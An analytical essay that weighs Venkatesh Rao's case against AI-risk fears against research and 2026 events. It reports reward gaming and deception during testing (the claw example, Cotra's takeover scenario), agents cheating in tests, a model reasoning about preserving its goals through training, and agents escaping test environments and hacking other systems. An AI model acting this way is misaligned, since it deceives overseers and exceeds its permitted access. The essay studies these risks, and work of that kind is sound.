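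ukc10014 allowed that Rao's criticism might be fair to the mass media, but saw no pseudo-traits in this research. The confusion Rao complains about does persist elsewhere. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the boundaries between AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as fluid, and ties all of them to fears of existential risk. Rao had a real target, then, but he treated the careless version of the fear as the only one.

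### The salamander

The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked in an article what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Rao turns the phrase "something it is like to be" into "SIILTBness" and uses it to test whether pseudo-traits refer to anything. He assumes that every animal at least as complex as a salamander has it.

To explore whether a computer might pass, Rao imagines a surgeon turning a salamander into robot A by replacing its neurons one by one with silicon circuits that do the same job. An engineer builds robot B to the same design all at once, and the two robots behave in much the same way. Perhaps the procedure slowly kills the salamander, and both robots are "zombies", the philosophers' term for things that act as if they had experience but have none. Perhaps A keeps the salamander's experience, or acquires some along the way, while B never has any. Or perhaps both have it. Rao finds none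 of these answers obviously right, so he stays open to the idea that a computer could have experience, partly out of generosity, since he doubts that computation alone can produce a mind.

Rao uses a salamander to show that experience has little to do with intelligence. The point is good, but it damages his own case. If an animal can have experience without being clever, a machine might be clever without having experience, so we can't infer what a machine can do from its lack of experience. The two robots damage his case further, because they behave alike even though one is a zombie, and a worm in their tank is in equal danger from both.

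### Bodies, and how the fears could become real

In the second half of the essay, Rao argues that an AI would have to be situated and embodied to have experience. A situated AI has a position in space and time and a boundary between itself and everything else. An embodied AI is made of matter that it works to protect or extend. A baby starts out in what William James called a "blooming, buzzing confusion" and sorts it into "I" and "not I". Rao thinks this works only because there is a world out there to sort. The baby can touch nearby things but only see distant ones, and its view changes predictably as it moves.

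He thinks the internet offers nothing like this. It is a junk-heap of recorded sensations and text that "isn't about anything" in the way an infant's visual field is about the world. A superintelligent GPT would therefore be like the superintelligent shade of blue in Douglas Adams's joke. At best, a language model has a kind of dream. Rao concedes this might make it dangerous, but only in the way a deluded person with a brick is dangerous.

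This argument seems hasty. A recipe is about food and a train timetable is about trains, even if the program that learns from them has never seen food or a train. One LessWrong reader added that the internet is full of webcams, seismographs and satellite feeds, and also controls traffic lights and factory robots.

Rao describes how the fears could become real. Developers would have to train an AI on vast amounts of structured sensory data, so that it formed a self, then increase its abilities until it became hostile or indifferent to people. He suspects AlphaGo Zero already had a faint, impoverished experience of this sort. In that scenario, alignment might be a coherent problem, a possibility he puts in the same class as ghosts.

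Byrnes objected that this concedes nearly everything, because if powerful AI needs a robot body, people can build one and eventually will. He asked Rao which of three things he believed: that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. Another reader copied the question into the comments.

Rao replied that a fully embodied AI would be a normal engineering problem, and that aligning it would be more like "aligning" with sharks or with the virus that causes Covid-19. He thought that a hundred times more computing power would not make an agent a hundred times more effective, because the world is too difficult. In his view, the benefit levels off and humans are already close to the limit, which may be why evolution has not produced anything smarter. He dismissed talk of machines that instantly copy themselves as hand-waving.

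Another commenter took Rao to be choosing "wouldn't be able to" and said he was ignoring the advantages an AI automatically gets from speed and copying. People who want to overthrow a government struggle to find reliable accomplices without getting arrested, whereas a program can run more copies of itself.

Rao's most important claim in the exchange is that intelligence levels off near the human level, because it would matter even if everything he says about experience were wrong. He offers little evidence for it. Human brains were limited by how much energy a body could supply and how large a head could be at birth, and data centres have neither limit. His claim that reality slows plans down is stronger, since experiments take time and factories need materials, but such delays would slow the danger rather than remove it.

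The comparison to a virus works against Rao. Covid-19 has killed millions of people, and normal risk management did not prevent it, yet hardly anyone thinks there is something it is like to be a virus. Rao said in the same reply that people are "not … doing great against viruses".

### Whether danger needs an inner life

Rao moves from "there is nothing it is like to be this machine" to "this machine poses no special danger", which requires the further premise that a thing without experience can't competently pursue a harmful goal. An example from chess casts doubt on that premise. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, notes in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that the chess computer Deep Blue picked moves that fitted into plans for checkmate, so it "aimed" at checkmate without desiring anything. He then imagines an assistant with a web browser and access to a bank account, whose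 user has asked it to get a great television at a great price. Lying to a seller could help the assistant do this, and would involve no malice.

There are also real examples of badly chosen goals. Ngo and his co-authors describe a program that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained to grab a ball with a claw, using human ratings of how well it seemed to do. It learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only looked like a grasp, and the raters rewarded it. They also cite digital organisms that evolved to recognise when they were being tested, stopped their unwanted behaviour during the test, and then resumed it. This behaviour can be described without asking what it was like to be one of the organisms. ukc10014 used evidence of this kind to argue that misbehaviour was already visible in small systems.

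The larger scenario that ukc10014 had in mind comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company that trains a model to do scientific research at a computer and rewards it when people like the results. The model learns a great deal about its training, including its human judges' mistakes. Because the judges sometimes reward a convincing falsehood over an unwelcome truth, occasional deception earns a higher score than honesty. This does limited harm in the laboratory. But once many copies are doing research faster than anyone can follow, the model can score even higher by taking control of the rewards. If people catch and penalise a failed attempt, they may only teach the model to wait for a better opportunity.

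Every step depends on what the model can do and what its training rewards. Later writers on risk also separate the danger from sentience. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls sentience "completely irrelevant" to the danger, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that an unconscious system could pose risks if it can tell when people are watching and adapt. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that even intelligence isn't necessary. Evolution has no mind, but it occasionally produces a deadly virus because it searches through so many possibilities. A powerful enough computer search for industrial robot designs could be dangerous for the same reason.

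*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that AI which is provably not conscious would be safer, partly because a system that believed itself conscious might decide that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's. But that danger would come from the belief, which a machine with no experience could presumably pick up from human writing, so it doesn't support Rao's condition.

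So the inference fails as it stands. Rao's question about experience doesn't rule out special dangers from AI, though this doesn't show that they exist. Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race ahead, this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and developers take only the most obvious precautions. She adopts the first and last to simplify the discussion and doesn't claim they are true. ukc10014 conceded that in 2022 the predicted failures existed only "in embryonic form", if at all.

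Rao could make a better defence by arguing that an agent needs experience of a world to be effective, so a machine without it would always blunder when it tried to get anything done. Byrnes suggested, with low confidence, that Rao had meant this all along. This argument would connect his two conditions to real danger and fit his view that realish domains are harder than closed games. It would also turn his philosophical claim into a prediction. ukc10014 proposed a modest test of whether a model trained only on text could respond to news of a death by finding the family's address, choosing a suitable florist and sending flowers with its owner's credit card. If such models could learn to do things like this reliably, Rao would have to give up either the claim that they have no experience or the claim that they need it to be effective.

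## How the claims have fared as AI improved

Rao built his theory around a chatbot that could write a passable school essay. By the end of 2026, AI had proved famous theorems and driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week, so the theory can now be tested against much more evidence.

### Theorems and taxis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had produced, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture means that for many optimisation problems, even finding an answer slightly better than the standard methods give is intractable. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch admits that in January he still expected a proof to take 10 to 20 years. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often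 papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

Rao (2026) offered an explanation in *The Curiously Playable Universe*, a month before OpenAI's release. It discusses AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so it got a clear verdict each time. Rao thinks mathematicians made this possible by spending a century turning mathematics from a wilderness into something like a game. People reasoned well about dice long before Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability its modern foundations, but those foundations let them apply the same methods to problems that had looked unrelated. Similarly, a program that encounters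 the word "Group" in Lean can use what mathematicians have already proved about groups instead of searching through raw logic.

This account held up quite well in October. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean certificate, but its prose was terrible. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. This looks like a small example of Moravec's wedge, since the AI was brilliant at work a program can check and worse than mediocre at writing for readers. But Gasarch mentions that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's model Claude for a clearer version and got one, so the bad writing seems to have come more from neglect than from inability.

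The timing is worse for Rao. If average performance in an open setting is in a higher category of difficulty than excellence in checkable mathematics, it should arrive later, but it arrived earlier in driving. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). Most of the famous theorems came later that year. The order is weak evidence, but Rao relied on it in 2022.

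The best example in Rao's favour also comes from Waymo. On 11 November, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Even very bad human drivers know what it means when a police car holds back traffic. Rao had this sort of unwritten rule in mind when he used a self-driving taxi to explain realish domains, and crash rates don't measure how well a car follows such rules.

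AI's results in forecasting are harder for Rao to explain away, because the subject is so open that questions can be about almost anything in the news. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 in spring 2025. Professional forecasters are much better than ordinary people, so bots that tie with them are well above mediocre.

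But forecasts can be checked, as proofs in Lean can. The world is open, yet each question eventually gets an answer, and anyone can then score the forecast. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), by the evaluation group METR, also separates tasks with checkable answers from tasks that are hard to score. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though it is harder to say how much.

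The distinction that has held up best is between work that someone can easily check and work that no one can. In 2022 Rao distinguished between mediocre and excellent work instead, but he has since moved towards this view. In his May 2026 essay *Commodity Intelligence*, he calls some domains "unexpectedly playable". They have enough regularity for a program to get surprisingly far, even though they aren't closed worlds like chess. His examples include code, protein folding and working out an object's shape from photographs.

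This revision is sensible, but it concedes much of the original claim. Realish domains were supposed to be difficult because they were open, and now some open domains may be playable. People could also use "playable" to explain any success if they can apply the word only after a machine has succeeded. Rao could fix this by naming in advance the domains he thinks will stay unplayable.

### The chatbot that knew too much

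"Commodity Intelligence" is mainly about a different question, whether general intelligence even exists for companies to scale up. It starts with a bot called vgr_zirp, which Rao had been training and tuning on his older writing. The bot ran on Claude Sonnet, and Rao called it "boringly omniscient and tasteless". It talked at length about subjects Rao knows nothing about and would walk away from. To make it sound more like him, he had to add filters modelled on his own ignorance and indifference.

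Rao concludes that language models supply commodity intelligence. He earlier compared them to index funds, which hold a little of every large company, but now thinks they are closer to a portfolio of coal, gold and potatoes, because the knowledge in them is mostly common and interchangeable. Knowledge can be a commodity even if few people have it. Textbooks on classical mechanics are widely available, but few people understand the subject, just as few people own much gold.

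Rao uses three writers to explain how knowledge gets into this state. At first a new idea overwhelms a handful of people, as in Benjamin Labatut's stories about scientists who go mad. Then a larger group explores it with some dread, as in H. P. Lovecraft. In the last stage, as in J. G. Ballard, everybody lives with it and hardly notices. Rao thinks AI is reliable when it learns from knowledge in this last stage. He applies this to an OpenAI proof that settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He says the proof may have been beyond human mathematicians, but they had spent 80 years making the area familiar.

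Rao thinks the fear of artificial general intelligence comes from confusing two meanings of "general." The word can mean generally available, as in general-knowledge quizzes, or universal and all-knowing. Today's models are general in the first sense, but people go from there to imagining a god. A truly general intelligence, he argues, would only have improved his bot, by making it a fuller version of him.

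The bot doesn't show this. Rao wanted it to imitate one man, blind spots included, so it had to know what he doesn't know. Even a very capable system can fail at that if it is poorly instructed. The bot is also a good small example of an alignment problem, though Rao wrote in 2021 that there was no such problem. It did not do what he wanted, and he had to build guardrails.

The larger difficulty is that ordinary material can lead to unusual work, as it did for Erdős, who also learned from textbooks. Moshkovitz said the Unique Games proof introduced a "completely new bizarre code", an encoding unlike those specialists already used, and called it alien. That doesn't seem to fit Rao's view of AI as ordinary. Rao could answer that specialists had been working on the conjecture for more than twenty years. But problems become famous because many people have worked on them, so he could say this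 about any famous problem, and no solution to one would count against his view.

Rao also lists conditions under which performance should degrade, and these claims are easier to test. He expects it to degrade over time, as a model's training data goes out of date. Yet the bots tied with professionals on forecasting questions from May to August 2026. He also expects it to degrade when a model trains on its own output without new information. AlphaProof is consistent with this claim, because Lean's proof checks provide new information.

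On the main question, the results support a modest sort of generality. One company's language model can write software, help a specialist find her way around an unreadable proof, and explain it to her colleagues. That is less than omniscience but more than quiz knowledge, and most arguments for worrying about AI have required only competence across many tasks. Rao says these models behave more like markets or weather than theology, but markets and weather have also ruined many people.

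### Cheating, escapes and ordinary security

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its "Frontier Hazard Tracker", which records how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and another Google model in 8.0%. Rao called this kind of behavior slacking in 2018, and Gray Swan could count it without deciding whether the models have subjective experience.

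The spread in cheating rates supports Rao's view in one way. If some developers can get cheating below 1% while others leave it above 50%, cheating looks like a defect that engineers can reduce, as they reduce brake failures.

Another finding is harder to group with bridges and thermostats. In "GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior" (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that this model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, which is about the most benign form of this behavior, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Cotra's scenario depends on a model that takes its own training into account, and in 2022 even ukc10014 conceded that such failures were embryonic at most. Such reasoning is no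 longer hypothetical, though it is only occasional and still far from a takeover.

The better defence available to Rao in 2022 was that a machine without experience would always blunder. METR's results greatly weaken that defence, because they include a model that succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person 27 hours.

The strongest evidence for Rao's view comes from security. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks". The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and the agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Rao predicted this in 2022, when a reader asked him about AI hackers. But these attacks involve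 people misusing AI, so they provide little evidence about AI that misbehaves by itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented, and denies that the models outsmarted their developers. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up a system for reporting such incidents.

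That may well be right, and it's close to Rao's view of normal engineering. But the standards existed, and two companies with strong reasons to follow them still had failures. Weak containment also doesn't explain why an AI system would leave its own environment and break into another, which ordinary equipment such as a crane doesn't do even when nobody fences it off.

Rao wrote about the OpenAI case, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, in "Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses" (August 2026), published in the section he then kept for AI-assisted essays. Walter Mitty is James Thurber's daydreamer, who turns dull errands into heroics. Rao is criticizing how people tell the story, and in his subtitle he calls the problems "metanarrative pathologies".

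Rao's concern about hyperanthropomorphism evidently still applies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a hugely popular account in which three "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, takes up a complaint about this language from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness. Although Seth rejected the talk of civilizations, he also said that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must massively improve how they test and contain them.

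### Rao on the safety movement and the pace of AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies, including his own, to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). The word "pacing" caught on quickly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) explains that pacing, unlike a pause, means choosing a speed, faster when security is in good shape and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht adds that nobody yet knows how it would work.

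The same month, Rao came out in favour of frontier pacing, for his own reasons. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The phrase adapts a soldiers' saying and implies that people should slow down now because they will get further that way.

This is a shift from 2021, when he thought slowing AI to the speed of human institutions would defeat its purpose, and from 2023, when he dismissed accelerationists as wishful. Pacing fits his theory of mediocrity fairly well, since it means holding something back, but the shift does not make him a convert to the safety movement.

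Four days later he attacked the movement at length in *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." He uses "the EA formation" for a loose network that includes effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the rationalists around LessWrong, AI safety research and parts of the AI industry. Several of its members are his friends. He says he used to find the network harmless and easy to ignore, but now takes it seriously because it has become too powerful.

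His main criticism is that these people express uncertainty within a model but seldom question the model itself. Someone who lowers their confidence from 80% to 60% looks modest, but may never ask what counts as value, which futures matter or who gets to set the priorities. He attributes this to abstract moral reasoning based on little evidence, combined with a strong urge to act on its conclusions.

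It's a fair warning about a movement with money and influence, but it has no bearing on whether Grok cheats. Apollo did have evidence for its finding, which it based on what a model wrote, while Rao's own case against the fears four years earlier had relied on an imaginary salamander.

His next target was panic about AI in general. Rao (2026), in *Cognitive Mercantilism*, compares it to the economic thinking that Joyce Appleby describes in her history of capitalism, *The Relentless Revolution*. He matches four beliefs:

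| Mercantilists on wealth | "Cognitive mercantilists" on intelligence |
|---|---|
| Wealth is finite, so one nation's gain is another's loss | Intelligence is a fixed stock in the best brains, and nations should hoard it |
| The poor are unruly and need elites to govern them | Less intelligent people will misuse AI, so elites must control it |
| Supply matters, and demand from the poor barely exists | Producing intelligence matters, and ordinary people's appetite for it barely exists |
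| Most people can only farm, and would otherwise be useless mouths | Most people can only do low-grade mental work, and automation will make their minds useless |

Rao expects that most people will consume a lot of intelligence without having to produce much of it, as happened with food. Farming became more productive, and people found other things to do. Rao himself eats better than a peasant despite having little skill at growing plants.

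The essay drew 935 likes on Rao's newsletter, three times as many as "EA Safety", the next most popular of that autumn. The essay's weak point is in Appleby's own history. Ordinary Britons got their tea, sugar and Indian cotton partly by working more, about 300 days a year instead of 250. Rao's peasants had something to sell, and he needs to explain what his consumers of intelligence will sell if AI does the thinking. The comparison also doesn't address the worry that AI agents break out of test environments.

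Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, criticizes such comparisons more generally, though he doesn't mention Rao. He argues that people start out uncertain, turn to history, and settle on a story with a tacitly reassuring end. Mercantilism is a very reassuring comparison in this sense, because readers already know that capitalism followed and that the peasants' descendants became rich.

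Rao's view of how much AI matters has changed too. He once described it as a formless modifier of other technologies. In his 2026 essay *AI in World Machine Theory*, he divides history into "world machines" that each last about a thousand years, and says the newest is beginning only because real AI has emerged. The scheme is arbitrary, as he acknowledges, but a technology that opens a new millennium is no longer ordinary in the everyday sense. His objection to godlike AI still stands, because he can say that steam engines also changed the world without being gods.

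### Two other versions of unexceptional AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They call AI normal in the sense that electricity is normal, so it can still have enormous effects. They argue that adoption is slow because a new method has to become a useful product, and then people and firms have to reorganise around it. It took decades, for example, to rearrange factories for electric motors. In dangerous settings, they add, regulation and caution slow adoption further, and California's freeway ban on Waymo is an example.

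"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument on slow adoption, so it can accept impressive test results that count against Rao's view. It did make one risky prediction about ability, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. After the tie in the summer of 2026, that prediction still narrowly holds. A more serious problem for the paper is that some dangers arise before adoption. The agents that hacked other systems were still in testing, before any customer had to reorganise its work to use them.

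titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, also doubts the usual stories of doom, but imagines mediocre AI doing great harm. In his story a corporation buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of the architects with a chatbot. A developer uses it to design a block of flats. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, nobody has planned a boiler room, and the residents get black mould. The developer still makes a larger profit than he would have with human architects. Other industries follow, experts who complain lose their jobs or their audience, and a nuclear warning system that relied on AI tools finally mistakes balloons for missiles.

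titotal says this probably won't happen, and parts of it have dated. His AI makes only slow progress outside fields with plenty of good data, and he has its makers hide how weak it is. But the flats don't depend on that. They require only a buyer who can't judge the work, a price low enough to tempt him, and someone else to live with the result. Rao's mediocre restaurant already had all of these, with the vegetarian in the part of the tenant.
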